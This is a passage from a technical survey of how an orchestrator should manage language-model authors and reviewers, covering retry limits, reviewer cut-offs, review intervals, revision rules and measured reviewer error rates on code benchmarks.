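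In the HumanEval experiment, when the harm from a defect was set at four times the benefit of a correct solution, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models. The decline was much more gradual for some models than for others, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why. The models are old, but the argument requires only tasks of mixed difficulty and a reviewer that passes some defects. The argument also implies that if a weak model's accepted solutions are right less often than a stronger model's first attempts, no number of retries will make the weak model as accurate as the stronger one.

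The reviewer's errors may also repeat from one attempt to the next. A reviewer that misreads a requirement could reject every correct solution and accept the first attempt that makes the same mistake. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) found correlated errors when one verifier judged a group of attempts at the same task, and notes that adding more verifiers to a vote would not remove this correlation. It could not fully separate the correlation from differences in task difficulty.

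An orchestrator with many tasks and one budget can send a task to the back of the queue after each failed attempt instead of retrying it immediately. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) proves that this solves more tasks per attempt than retrying each one to completion, for any mix of difficulties and any reviewer with J above zero. In the paper's illustration, an orchestrator with 120 attempts for eight coding problems gets stuck on the third problem if it has to finish each one before starting the next. Moving on saves attempts but doesn't make a late acceptance more trustworthy, so the limit on attempts per task still matters.

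### Making the cut-off stricter

When the reviewer gives a score, the orchestrator can raise the cut-off instead of adding reviews. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, show that the outcome on a given task depends only on the author's accuracy and the reviewer's ROC curve. As the cut-off becomes stricter, the accuracy of accepted work approaches

sp / (sp + 1 − p)

where s is the slope of the curve at its strict end, the corner where almost nothing passes.

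In the running example, the strict cut-off accepts 60% of correct work and 5% of defective work, a ratio of 12. It gives an error of 2.0% and takes 2.04 attempts on average. If the curve is a straight line from that point to the corner where nothing is accepted, the ratio is 12 at every stricter cut-off, so the error stays at 2.0% while the number of attempts rises. If some correct work scores higher than any defective work, a strict enough cut-off removes the error with a finite average number of attempts.

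A small trial cannot distinguish these cases, because results at lenient cut-offs depend on the other end of the curve. Dorner and colleagues prove that, even when the curve is well-behaved and accuracy is still improving, the same early results can precede either no further gain or eventual perfect accuracy. On one grade-school mathematics question, the gains from different verifiers were similar at first and then diverged. Drawing a fixed number of attempts and keeping the highest-scoring one approaches the same accuracy limit but uses more computation on the way.

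A cut-off may also need resetting when the author changes. In tests of 19 reward models, which score answers, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* found that a stronger author's wrong answers passed a fixed cut-off more often than a weaker author's. The difference disappeared when the experimenters adjusted the cut-off so that the same share of each author's correct answers passed.

### How many steps to run between reviews

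Reviewing every step of a chain can cost more than doing the work. The orchestrator can instead let the author run k steps before each review, and return to the last accepted point if the review fails. Increasing k reduces the money spent on reviews but increases the amount of work a single error destroys.

Zhao and colleagues find the best interval for a perfect reviewer with a fixed price. If a review costs v times as much as a step and each step is correct with probability p, the expected cost per completed step is

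(1 + v/k) / p^k

When errors are rare and reviews don't take too much work, the total work is lowest with a review about every k = √(v/(1 − p)) steps. Computer engineers have long used a similar square-root rule to decide how often a long calculation should save its state. Suppose 1% of steps go wrong and a review takes as much work as four steps. The formula gives a review every 20 steps, close to the exact answer of 18. With a review every 18 steps, the chain takes 1.46 times as much work as the steps alone, compared with 5.05 times if the orchestrator reviews every step and 2.84 times if it reviews every 100 steps.

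The rule assumes that a review takes the same effort however many steps it covers. If the effort is strictly proportional to the number of steps, longer intervals save no reviewing effort, and it is best to review every step. When the reviewer is a language model that has to read everything the author did, the effort is partly fixed and partly grows with the number of steps, so the best interval is shorter than the rule gives.

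A reviewer can combine light, imperfect reviews with occasional thorough ones. In one example from the paper, 5% of steps go wrong, and a light review has an fa of 1% and an fr of 5%. A light review takes as much effort as 0.2 steps, and a perfect review takes as much as 2 steps. Over 1,020 steps, using only perfect reviews takes effort equal to at least 1.81 steps for each step in the chain. Two light reviews of every step take 1.63 and leave up to a 5% chance that the chain fails. One light review of every step and a perfect review every 51 steps take 1.41, and the final result is always correct.

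### A test on GPT-6 Astra

Zhao and colleagues tested their predictions on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, using chains of 16 arithmetic steps on numbers of up to 16 digits. They estimated error rates and the work required from one set of chains, then fixed their forecasts before running new chains. The model made an error on 4.9% of steps. They forecast that 45% of chains would succeed without review, and 51 of 100 did. When a review counted as 1, 4 or 16 steps of work, they forecast that reviewing every 4, 8 or 16 steps, respectively, would require the least work among the intervals tested. The measurements confirmed all three forecasts.

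They also compared several policies, including unreviewed work, repeated sampling, step-by-step review and returning to an earlier point. The rule fixed in advance set a review every four steps. Of the policies that met the target of at most 10% failures on 100 new chains, this one used the least work. It failed once and used 25.2 step-equivalents per chain, exactly as forecast. But the reviewer of each four-step segment was an ordinary program that calculated the right answer, so the comparison supports the interval rule but provides little evidence about reviewers that make mistakes.

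Their experiment on linked mathematics problems did use the model as a reviewer. When the author saw only the information needed for each problem and a reviewer accepted or rejected each answer, all 70 chains of 16 problems were entirely correct. When the model answered a whole chain in one call, 64 were. The first setup both changed how the author worked and added a reviewer, so the comparison does not show how much the reviewer contributed.

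The arithmetic experiment also contradicted one of the theory's simplifying assumptions, because error rates varied sharply between states of the chain (the intermediate numbers). A single average rate accurately forecast the cost of the four-step policy but did not describe the repeated samples well. The reviewing model also accepted the author's natural mistakes at a different rate from errors the experimenters had planted, so an fa measured on planted defects may not apply to real ones.

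Zhao and colleagues can still bound the average number of tries when error rates vary. If the chance of an error at each step is between 2% and 10%, a four-step segment takes between 1.08 and 1.52 tries on average. But the chance of an error must stay within that range after the orchestrator returns to an earlier point, and it won't if the author makes the same mistake every time it reaches a particular state.

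## Theory: when rejected work is sent back for revision

When the orchestrator sends rejected work back for revision, the author starts from the rejected version and the reviewer's objection. The revision repairs defective work with probability r and spoils correct work with probability d, so its value depends on how likely the rejected version is to be correct already.

### The gain from one revision

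A revision turns defective work into correct work with probability (1 − b)r and correct work into defective work with probability bd. It therefore changes the probability that the work is correct by

(1 − b)r − bd

which is positive only if

b < r/(r + d)

Revision helps when the odds that the work is correct are below r/d. If r is 0.5 and d is 0.2, the threshold is 2.5, which corresponds to a belief of 0.714 that the work is correct.

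In the running example (p = 0.80, fr = 0.15, fa = 0.20), a rejected piece has a 43% chance of being correct, and one revision raises that to 63%. If the author were right 95% of the time, with the same reviewer and the same skill at revision, a rejected piece would have a 78% chance of being correct, and one revision would lower that to 73%. Revision hurts in the second case because more of the rejected pieces are already correct and can be spoiled. With this reviewer, revision stops helping once the author is right more than 93% of the time.

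These figures compare revising a piece with accepting it as it is. For the 80% author, a fresh attempt would be better than either if it still had an 80% chance of success. But rejected tasks tend to be harder than average, so its chance is probably lower, and revision is better if that chance is below 63%.

Reitich's *Correction and Corruption* (2026) derives the same inequality for systems that revise every answer. If 75% of answers are correct before revision, the repair rate must be more than three times the damage rate for accuracy to rise. At 95%, it must be more than 19 times the damage rate, so a damage rate above about 5% lowers accuracy even if every wrong answer is repaired. Accuracy before and after revision isn't enough to determine either rate. In the GPT-4 experiment by Huang and colleagues, correct answers fell from 191 to 183 out of 200. Reitich points out that the revisions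 could have done anything from repairing none of the nine wrong answers and spoiling eight right ones to repairing all nine and spoiling 17.

The rates also depend on the whole procedure. Reitich gave Llama 3.2 and Mistral each other's worked solutions to 500 arithmetic problems. This lowered Llama's accuracy from 84% to 67% and raised Mistral's from 35% to 85%.

When an orchestrator revises only rejected work, d should be the share of wrongly rejected pieces that become incorrect when revised in response to the reviewer's false objection. The rates from Tanveer's self-review pilot (r = 22%, d = 17%) put the boundary at 57%, well above the 31% chance that a rejected solution was correct, so revision helped. If the author had been right 90% of the time, with the same rates, revising a rejected solution would have lowered its chance of being correct by about 8 percentage points.

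### Round costs and the defect loss

Suppose the orchestrator will accept whatever the author sends back. Revising first costs c and reduces the expected defect loss by L times the gain, so it is worthwhile when

b < (r − c/L)/(r + d)

With the same r and d, the boundary is 0.43 if shipping a defect is as bad as running 5 rounds, 0.57 if it is as bad as running 10, and 0.70 if it is as bad as running 100. If shipping a defect is no worse than running 2 rounds, revision is never worthwhile.

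A larger L makes the cost of a round matter less, but it never raises the boundary above r/(r + d), because L multiplies the harm from damage as well as the benefit from repair. Consider the 95% author's rejected piece, and suppose a person could deliver correct work at a cost of 20c. The expected losses, in units of c, are:

| Defect loss L | Accept now | Revise once, then accept | Hand over to a person |
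|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11 | 14 | 20 |
| 100 | 22 | 28 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 219 | 267 | 20 |

As L rises, the best choice changes from accepting the piece to handing it over, because higher stakes can justify paying for a person. Revising the piece and accepting the result without checking it is never best, because the revision is more likely to spoil the work than to repair it.

This assumes that a defect introduced by revision is as harmful as one that was already there. Zhang weights damage by λ relative to the value of a repair, which moves the cost-free boundary to r/(r + λd). If damage counts twice as much (λ = 2), perhaps because the user already relies on the working version, the boundary in the example falls from 0.714 to 0.556. Zhang's experiments used only equal weights.

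### Updating the belief from round to round

Wu and colleagues built this boundary into a stopping rule called VRR-Stop, short for verify, repair, repeat. It revises only if the expected gain exceeds a minimum, τ, which corresponds to c/L. If S of the reviewer's M votes on the current version are acceptances and the belief before the votes was b₀, Bayes' rule gives a new belief of

b = b₀(1 − fr)^S fr^(M−S) / [b₀(1 − fr)^S fr^(M−S) + (1 − b₀)fa^S (1 − fa)^(M−S)]

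If the orchestrator then asks for a revision, the next round starts from a belief of

b(1 − d) + (1 − b)r

Suppose the reviewer in the running example votes three times and rejects the piece twice. If the author is right 80% of the time, the belief is then 0.37, and the orchestrator should ask for a revision. If the author is right 95% of the time, the belief is 0.74, just above the boundary, and only a third rejection would justify a revision. An orchestrator that follows the majority would ask for a revision in both cases.

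The update also shows why a pass in a later round is less reassuring. If the 80% author's first version passes a single review, it has a 94% chance of being correct. If the first version fails and the revision passes, the revision has an 88% chance, because it had only a 63% chance before the second review.

The reviewer's error rates affect b but not the boundary, which depends only on the author's revisions. Errors in estimating these quantities matter only if they put b on the wrong side of the boundary. Wu and colleagues therefore act with confidence only when the estimated gain differs from τ by more than its margin of error. As before, repeated votes help only if each is a fresh judgement, so running a deterministic test suite eight times counts as one vote.

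### Where repeated revision settles

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, studied what happens when a model revises every answer repeatedly. In the notation used here, accuracy after t rounds is

r/(r + d) − (1 − r − d)^t × [r/(r + d) − initial accuracy]

With repeated revision, accuracy approaches r/(r + d) from any starting point, unless r + d is 0 or 2. If r is 0.5 and d is 0.2, accuracy falls from 80% to 74%, then to 72%, and settles at 71%. This limit equals the revision boundary because repairs and damage balance there. A revision raises expected correctness below the boundary and lowers it above.

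Yang and colleagues used measurements from a single round to predict accuracy over five rounds, and the predictions closely matched the results across the models and tasks they tried. They also set the initial accuracy of Llama3-8B to values from 0% to 100%, and the final accuracy was the same each time. When the revision prompt was "Are you sure?", accuracy on grade-school word problems approached a limit below its initial value, so repeated revision made the answers worse.

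The upper bound that Yang and colleagues describe, r/(r + d), applies only when the orchestrator revises everything, regardless of the reviewer's verdict. In the running example, doing so makes 71% of the final results correct, compared with 92% if the orchestrator revises only rejected work and stops when a version passes. Even an imperfect reviewer can protect most correct work from unnecessary changes. With a perfect reviewer, the author revises only defective work, and accuracy approaches 100%.

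When r + d exceeds 1, defective work is more likely to be correct after a revision than correct work is. Accuracy then alternates above and below its limit as it approaches it. One of Wu and colleagues' stress tests was in this range, with r at 0.32 and d at 0.79.

### Why the pass rate can rise while correctness falls

The share of work that passes review is related to the share that is correct, Q, by

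pass rate = fa + J × Q

If the reviewer checks every version and its error rates stay fixed with J above zero, the expected pass rate and correctness move in the same direction. But orchestrators often stop reviewing a piece once it passes, so the number of passed pieces can only grow. Suppose the 95% author delivers 100 pieces. The reviewer passes 82 of them, and the author revises the other 18. After another review, a dashboard would show that 94 have passed, but the number of correct pieces would have fallen from 95 to about 94.2.

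The pass rate can also mislead when the reviewer's error rates change between rounds. Suppose the 80% author revises everything until correctness falls to 71%, and the remaining defects are convincing enough to raise fa from 20% to 50%. The pass rate then rises from 72% to 75%. Wu and colleagues traced one such case. The author's correct answer of $75 received four of eight votes. The experimenters had changed "every 10 minutes" to "every 17 minutes" in the author's copy of the problem, and the wrong revised answer of $40 received six votes.

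If J is close to zero, the pass rate barely changes with correctness. At a J of 0.03, a fall of 50 percentage points in correctness lowers the pass rate by only 1.5 points, which random variation can easily hide. *Verification Mirage* (2026) measured the decline in correctness directly, using questions about medical images. In a five-round loop with an ordinary model reviewer, average accuracy over six models and five datasets fell from 41.2% to 38.6%, and some of the initial errors were never corrected because the reviewer accepted them.

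### Looking more than one round ahead

VRR-Stop compares accepting the current version with revising it exactly once, and does not consider what a later review might catch. Considering later reviews changes whether to accept or revise the 95% author's work.

The first revision lowers the chance that a rejected piece is correct from 78% to 73%. But if the reviewer checks the revised version, the orchestrator can accept it if it passes and ask for a second revision if it fails. Pieces that fail twice have a 34% chance of being correct, so a second revision helps them. With this second step, 82% of the originally rejected pieces end up correct, compared with 78% if they are accepted at once. Revising until a version passes raises the figure to 90% and takes 1.6 revisions on average, which is worthwhile if L is more than about 13 times the cost of a round.

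High stakes can therefore justify a first revision that is expected to do harm, provided that another review follows and the orchestrator can act on it. That review helps only if a rejection leads to something better, such as revising again, returning to the older version or handing the work to a person.

The benefit also depends on later revisions continuing to repair defects. In the two-revision plan, the second revision must repair at least 32% of the remaining defects for the plan to beat accepting the original. In one of Wu and colleagues' more favourable settings, the repair rate fell from 41.5% in the first round to 3.2% in the fifth, probably because the author fixed the easy errors first. If the damage rate had stayed at its initial 2%, this drop would have lowered the one-step boundary from 0.95 to about 0.62.

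The decline is not universal, since Yang and colleagues found nearly constant rates for Llama3-8B, but other work is consistent with Wu and colleagues' measurements. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) tested up to five rounds of self-revision and found no further gains after the first. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, which tested GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on programming problems, found that recovery depends overwhelmingly on the task. As with fresh attempts, repeated rejections are a sign of a hard task, and an orchestrator that uses the first round's r to plan later rounds will revise too often.

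### Keeping the older version

The orchestrator can also limit damage by saving the version it sent back. Suppose it asks for one revision, accepts the new version if it passes review, and otherwise returns to the old one. A repair then helps only if the reviewer passes it, and damage hurts only if the reviewer misses it. The gain becomes

(1 − b)r(1 − fr) − bd·fa

If rounds are free, revision is worthwhile while the odds that the work is correct are below

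(r/d) × (1 − fr)/fa

In the running example, the reviewer raises the boundary by a factor of 4.25, from odds of 2.5 to 10.6, or from a belief of 0.714 to 0.914. Revising the 95% author's rejected piece now raises its chance of being correct from 78% to 84%, which is worthwhile if L is more than about 16 times the cost of a round. If J is zero, the multiplier is 1 and the boundary stays at 0.714.

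The calculation assumes that the reviewer's errors on the two versions are independent. This is doubtful when the author spoils the work to satisfy a false objection, because the reviewer is then likely to approve the result. If the reviewer approved all work spoiled in this way, the boundary would fall to 0.68, slightly below its value without the second review.

When they can't trust their estimates of the reviewer's error rates, Wu and colleagues use a more cautious rule called VRR-Guard. The new version replaces the saved one only if it receives at least δ more votes. If the saved version is correct and the new one is defective, the probability of a wrong replacement in one round is at most

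exp[−(MJ + δ)²/(2M)]

With eight votes, a margin of five and the running example's reviewer, this bound is about 0.15%. Requiring that margin would also discard about 30% of successful repairs. The rule needs no estimates of r, d or the error rates, but it assumes that the reviewer is equally accurate on both versions.

Other systems keep earlier versions in different ways. In *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving* (2026), a model compares each revised proof and its compiler errors with the best proof so far, and the revision replaces that proof only if it looks more promising. *CyberCorrect* (2026) returns to the previous answer if a revision raises the estimated severity of errors by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) keeps the initial favourite as an option alongside repaired versions of the best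 two candidates and a solution that takes a new approach.

Choosing between versions cannot save the work of revision, as Zhang points out, because the author has already done it. To save that work, an orchestrator has to decide from the first version alone whether to request a revision.

### Optimal stopping with an observed score

Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, solve the whole sequence of decisions for a case in which the orchestrator can observe the quality of each version. A version has a score between 0 and 1, and the orchestrator always keeps the best one so far. If the score of the saved version is x after k rounds, the value of acting optimally from then on is

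V_k(x) = max{βx, −c + E[V_{k+1}(x′)]}

This is a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a decision now in terms of the best decisions later. The first option is to stop and receive βx, where β is the value of a perfect score. The second is to run another round, which subtracts c from the value, and continue with the new best score, x′. E denotes the average over the possible results. The orchestrator must stop at the final permitted round, so one can solve the equation backwards from there.

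Hammar and colleagues prove that the solution is to use the same score threshold in every round before the last. The proof requires that a higher current score never leads to a lower next score, that the expected improvement shrinks as the score rises, and that the saved score never falls. Under these conditions, if another round isn't worthwhile now, no later round will be either. The orchestrator therefore only needs to look one round ahead, and should stop when β times the expected improvement is no more than c.

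With a saved version, a bad revision wastes c but can't harm the result, so the effective damage rate is zero. The threshold can therefore rise to a perfect score as β grows, whereas the revision boundary without a saved version stops at r/(r + d).

In a test of the method on EffiBench, a set of programming tasks that measures the efficiency of code, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini Flash-Lite 3.1 and GPT Codex Mini 5.1 each revised their solutions to 50 tasks for ten rounds. Code that failed its tests scored zero, and working code scored higher if it used less time and memory. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds, while the cost grew steadily, by about 1 cent a round with Haiku, 0.25 cents with Gemini and 0.5 cents with Codex Mini.

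Hammar and colleagues used these runs to estimate how the current score predicts the next one, then ran simulations to find the best threshold for each model at four values of β. When they tested the thresholds on 50 other tasks, the threshold policy achieved the highest average payoff after costs in all 12 combinations of model and β. It beat policies with a fixed number of rounds, from one to six, and an adaptive method from earlier work. The best fixed number of rounds rose with β, so a cap that suits a low-value script may be too low for valuable code. The estimated relationship between scores met the conditions of the proof, but Hammar and colleagues treated it as exact.

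The method depends on a score that measures what the user cares about. Speed and memory use are easy to measure, but incorrect code can still pass the tests. If such code gets a high score, the orchestrator will save it and may later discard a correct but slower version. If the score is a reviewer's yes or no, the best version so far is the first one to pass, whether or not it is correct.

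## Measured error rates of language-model reviewers

Every rule so far needs values for fa and fr. In tests on code, language models usually reject correct work much more often than they accept defective work, though both rates vary widely with the prompt and the evidence. In mathematics, accepting defective work is often the more common error.

### Asking for an explanation and a fix

Jin and Chen used 737 pairs of short Python programs from HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, a collection of small algorithms with known bugs. Each pair had one program labelled correct and one labelled defective. The five models judged the programs without running them. The simplest prompt asked only for a verdict, and the fullest was the three-part prompt described earlier. The results on HumanEval were:

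| Model | fr, verdict only | fr, explanation and fix | fa, verdict only | fa, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 73% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26% | 36% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26% | 34% | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 84% | 17% | 6.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 36% | 49% | 6.7% | 4.9% |

The fullest prompt caught a few more defects but rejected many more correct programs. With GPT-4o, false acceptances fell from 4 to 0 and false rejections rose from 43 to 120, out of 164 defective and 164 correct programs. If the author is right 80% of the time and the orchestrator can only accept or refuse, the fullest prompt is worth using only if L is more than 77 times W. J also fell for all five models, so their verdicts became less informative as well as stricter. When the prompt requested an explanation without a fix, Mistral instead rejected fewer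 correct programs (31%) and accepted more defective ones (15%).

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct code by their main reason. For every model, the four most common reasons were the logic errors and unstated requirements mentioned earlier, alleged boundary errors, such as "less than" where the code needed "at most" (13% overall), and misreadings of the requirement (12%). Together, these made up 87% of the explanations. The alleged logic errors often came without any input on which the program would fail, so the code's author would have had nothing to test.

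Some of the reviewers' explanations contradicted their verdicts. When GPT-4o contradicted itself, it had usually rejected a program that its explanation described as correct. Gemini usually did the reverse, answering YES and then describing a defect. An orchestrator that reads only the YES or NO will miss both kinds of contradiction.

### Newer reviewers and corrected labels

In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag repeated the test in November 2026 with six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. The replication used the original programs and prompts, and added Java translations of the HumanEval programs to the audited set. False rejection was much lower, and it fell further as Farrag corrected the labels:

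| Reviewers and labels | fr, verdict only | fr, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Original five models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Newer six models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Newer six models, audited labels | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Newer six models, adjudicated labels | 3.7% | 5.9% |

On the original labels, the newer models made about a third as many false rejections as the older ones, but the fullest prompt still increased false rejections by a factor of about 1.4, as it had in the first study. Sampling settings and system prompts also changed between the studies, so better models may not explain the whole improvement. The false acceptance rate was about 1% with either prompt on both the audited and the adjudicated labels. Error rates varied far more between reviewers than between prompts. When asked only for a verdict, GLM 5.3 Flash had a false rejection rate of 1.9%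 on the audited labels, while GPT-6 Luna's was 24.8%.

The audit found that the released MBPP tests, which were supposed to establish which programs worked, defined their assertions but never called them, so any function that loaded passed. Eight programs labelled correct failed stronger tests. They were counted 46 times in total because the 533 MBPP pairs contained only 91 distinct requirements. More than half of the distinct MBPP programs labelled defective didn't compile, mostly because of indentation errors that the prompt told reviewers to ignore. Farrag found that 28 of these were apparently correct once the indentation was restored. If a reviewer followed the instructions and accepted them, the benchmark counted 28 false acceptances.

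Farrag ran every program against the strongest public tests and kept those whose labels agreed with the results, but some of the remaining labels were still wrong. Farrag then checked disputed programs against their written requirements, concentrating on "correct" programs that a reviewer had rejected, and found that 79 of the 424 failed on valid inputs. One task asks for the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For an input of 7, the supposedly correct program returns 6, but 6 factorial is 720, which is not divisible by 7. The reviewer was right to reject that program, but the rejection had been counted as false.

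If a share e of the programs labelled correct is really defective, and the reviewer catches those defects at its usual rate, the measured false rejection rate is

(1 − e)fr + e(1 − fa)

If 10% of the work labelled correct is actually incorrect, a reviewer that rejects 5% of correct work and accepts 1% of incorrect work will have a measured false-rejection rate of 14.4%. A perfect reviewer would have a measured rate of 10%, because it would reject all the mislabelled work. Wrong labels therefore distort the results of good reviewers most.

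Farrag looked for defects mostly in rejected programs, so some defective programs that every reviewer accepted probably still count as correct, which makes the adjudicated fr slightly too low. It is also debatable which programs should count as defective. If programs that fail only at a numeric limit, for example through integer overflow, count as correct, fr rises to 5.0% for a bare verdict and 8.7% with an explanation and fix.

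The 79 overlooked defects also cast doubt on the fa of 1%, which describes the benchmark's planted bugs, most of them easier to see. Of the 406 rejections of "correct" programs for which Farrag could test an edit, 285 were of programs later shown to be defective. With the fullest prompt, the six reviewers gave at most 474 verdicts on those 79 programs, so they accepted them roughly 40% of the time. The true rate for defects of this kind is probably higher, because the search for overlooked defects began with rejected programs.

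*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) reports a similar difference between real and artificial bugs in the same designs. The benchmark contains 114 pairs of correct and defective modules in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. Simulation confirmed the labels. Twelve models reviewed the modules one at a time, with the specification. For 42 of the designs, Mahmud had both a real bug made by a code-writing model and an artificial one made by a single small change. The reviewers missed 5.6% of the real bugs and 1.8% of the artificial ones.

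Wrong labels can also inflate the false-acceptance rate, fa. Before settling on the 114 pairs, Mahmud removed six in which the module labeled defective matched the correct version's logic and had failed only because of simulator timing. Those six pairs had produced half of all apparent false acceptances.

### When the reviewer's edit replaces the work

A false rejection does no direct harm if the orchestrator only asks for another opinion, but it can if the orchestrator applies the reviewer's corrected code. Farrag tested 406 edits that reviewers proposed for audited correct programs. Of these, 50 failed the tests and 21 did not run, so 17.5% broke the program. After Farrag excluded the programs later shown to be defective, 35 of the remaining 121 edits (28.9%) broke the program.

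The edits to defective programs were much more successful. The proposed code passed the tests in 93.1% of the reviews that correctly rejected a program, and in 85.1% on the two strongest test suites. A model judge also found that 99.5% of the explanations identified the planted bug. Jin and Chen found that only 38% to 75% of explanations matched the recorded bug category, but an explanation can identify the right line without using the benchmark's name for the bug.

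An orchestrator that applies the reviewer's edits can use these figures as r and d. With r at 85.1% and d at 28.9%, an edit helps if the rejected program has less than a 75% chance of being correct. At the adjudicated error rates, a rejected program falls below that threshold unless the author is right more than about 98% of the time. The programs were short and most of the bugs were planted, so r is likely to be lower in ordinary work.

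A reviewer's proposed fix can also help test whether its objection is correct. Jin and Chen's filter runs the original program and the proposed fix on the same tests and on extra inputs written by a model. If both behave alike, or the fix fails where the original works, the filter overturns the rejection. This cut the average false-rejection rate from 55% to 16% on HumanEval and from 69% to 29% on MBPP, but slightly raised the false-acceptance rate for most models.

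In Farrag's replication, the filter lowered fr on the Python programs only from 12.5% to 8.6% and raised fa from 0.8% to 1.2%. Many of the remaining rejections were justified. In 82 cases, the fix and the original "correct" program gave different outputs on some input, and in 64 of those the requirement allowed that input. The fix's output matched the requirement in 57 cases, and the original program's output did in 2.

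### Reasoning before the verdict

Asking for reasons need not raise false rejection. In Mahmud's main test, eleven of the twelve reviewers accepted at most 3.5% of defective modules, but fr ranged from 1.8% for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 58.8% for GPT-4.1. Many rejections of correct modules rested on misapplied language rules or on invented requirements about delays or reset style. The default prompt asked for the verdict first and the reason afterwards. Mahmud then reversed the order and told the reviewers to trace the circuit's behaviour step by step before deciding:

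| Reviewer | fr, verdict first | fr, reason first | fa, verdict first | fa, reason first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 19.3% | 1.8% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 53.5% | 18.4% | 2.6% | 14.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 38.6% | 15.8% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.9% | 19.3% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.3% | 3.5% | 0.9% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.8% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 1.8% |

The change helped the weaker reviewers most, but GPT-4.1 and its smaller version also became more likely to accept defects. For an author who is right 80% of the time, reason-first GPT-4.1 is the better one-shot reviewer unless L is more than about 22 times W. An orchestrator guarding a payroll system might still prefer the other version, even though it rejects most correct work.

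Mahmud tested the two changes separately on the first three models in the table. Moving the reason before the verdict raised accuracy by 8 points on average. Adding the instruction to trace the circuit lowered accuracy by 1 point when the verdict still came first, but the two changes together raised it by 13 points. In 15 of the verdict-first responses, the model gave one verdict and then reasoned to the opposite one. For instance, Gemma 4 called a module correct and then explained that the module computed XOR where the specification required XNOR. All 15 verdicts were right when the reason came first.

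This may be why explanations did not help in Jin and Chen's experiment, where the verdict also came first, but it doesn't explain why they did harm. A request for a fix may suggest to the model that something needs fixing, but neither Jin and Chen's experiment nor Farrag's replication isolates that cause.

Repeating the review was less useful than changing the prompt. Mahmud had each of three models review every module five times, and all five verdicts agreed in 93% to 94% of cases. Taking the majority verdict left accuracy unchanged or lowered it by up to 1.3 points. Farrag's reviewers were a little less consistent. When a reviewer happened to judge a program again after wrongly rejecting it, it accepted the program in 28 of 167 cases.

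Using two different models as reviewers gave the orchestrator more options. When Mahmud required acceptance from both Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, no defective module passed, but 14% of correct ones failed. When acceptance from either Haiku or Gemini 3.1 Pro was enough, the false-acceptance rate was 3.5% and the false-rejection rate was 0.9%.

### Evidence that settles the question

Reviewers of larger changes often have to notice something that is missing. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, tested this with patches that GPT-5.4 wrote for reported problems in open-source Python projects. Of the 154 patches, 101 failed the projects' hidden tests, most often because they omitted required behaviour. One patch was supposed to make a Django function reject any value other than true or false. It checked whether the value was in a list of those two, but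 Python treats the number 1 as equal to true, so the function still accepted 1.

The reviewers were older or smaller models, and they could accept, reject or declare themselves uncertain. When Llama 3.1 8B saw only the patch, it accepted all nine patches with omissions in a preliminary set. Guo and colleagues then organised the evidence for the reviewers by listing the requirements, the changed code and possible gaps, without checking whether the gaps were real. Finally, they supplied the results of the official tests. On 122 further patches, the share that each reviewer rejected was:

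| Reviewer | Defective, unchecked evidence | Acceptable, unchecked evidence | Defective, test results | Acceptable, test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 75% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 69% | 66% | 96% | 9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 43% | 44% | 91% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 51% | 41% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 28% | 19% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 62% | 100% | 0% |

The unchecked list led reviewers to catch more defects, but also to reject good patches almost as often as bad ones, so an orchestrator would have learned very little from a rejection.

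Seeing the official test results largely solved the problem for five of the six reviewers. Those results also determined the labels, so the reviewers' performance with them is an upper limit rather than a forecast for deployed systems. An orchestrator that has decisive test results should apply them with ordinary code anyway. In the errors that Guo and colleagues examined, small reviewers sometimes reported that the tests had failed when the evidence they were given showed that the tests had passed.

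Guo and colleagues built a pipeline that judges patches without the official tests. It rejects empty patches and patches that introduce errors visible without running the code. A model then writes a test for the requested behaviour, and the pipeline keeps the test only if it fails on the original, unpatched project. Llama 3.1 8B judges any patches that remain undecided. On 121 patches, the pipeline rejected 76% of the defective ones but also 66% of the acceptable ones, and 19 of its 21 false rejections came from Llama.

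The generated tests were weak evidence too. A patch that failed one was defective 82% of the time, and a patch that passed was acceptable only 30% of the time. In the whole set, 74% of patches were defective and 26% were acceptable. If the patches that reached this stage had a similar mix, neither result should have changed the orchestrator's belief much.

Farrag tried a kind of evidence that takes less work to produce, running the examples printed in the requirement and showing the reviewer the results. This lowered fr by 1.5 percentage points on the audited labels and made no clear difference on the adjudicated ones. Printed examples rarely cover the unusual inputs on which reviewers and programs disagreed.

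Letting the reviewer run code did not ensure that it gathered useful evidence either. Farrag had OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent, review 300 HumanEval programs using GPT-6.2 Astra. It accepted no defective programs but rejected 18.2% of those labelled correct, compared with an average of 8.8% for the six ordinary reviewers. The agent issued commands in 171 reviews, and in 168 of them it replaced the submitted program with its own version and ran only that. Such a run can show that the agent's version works, but not that the submitted one is faulty.

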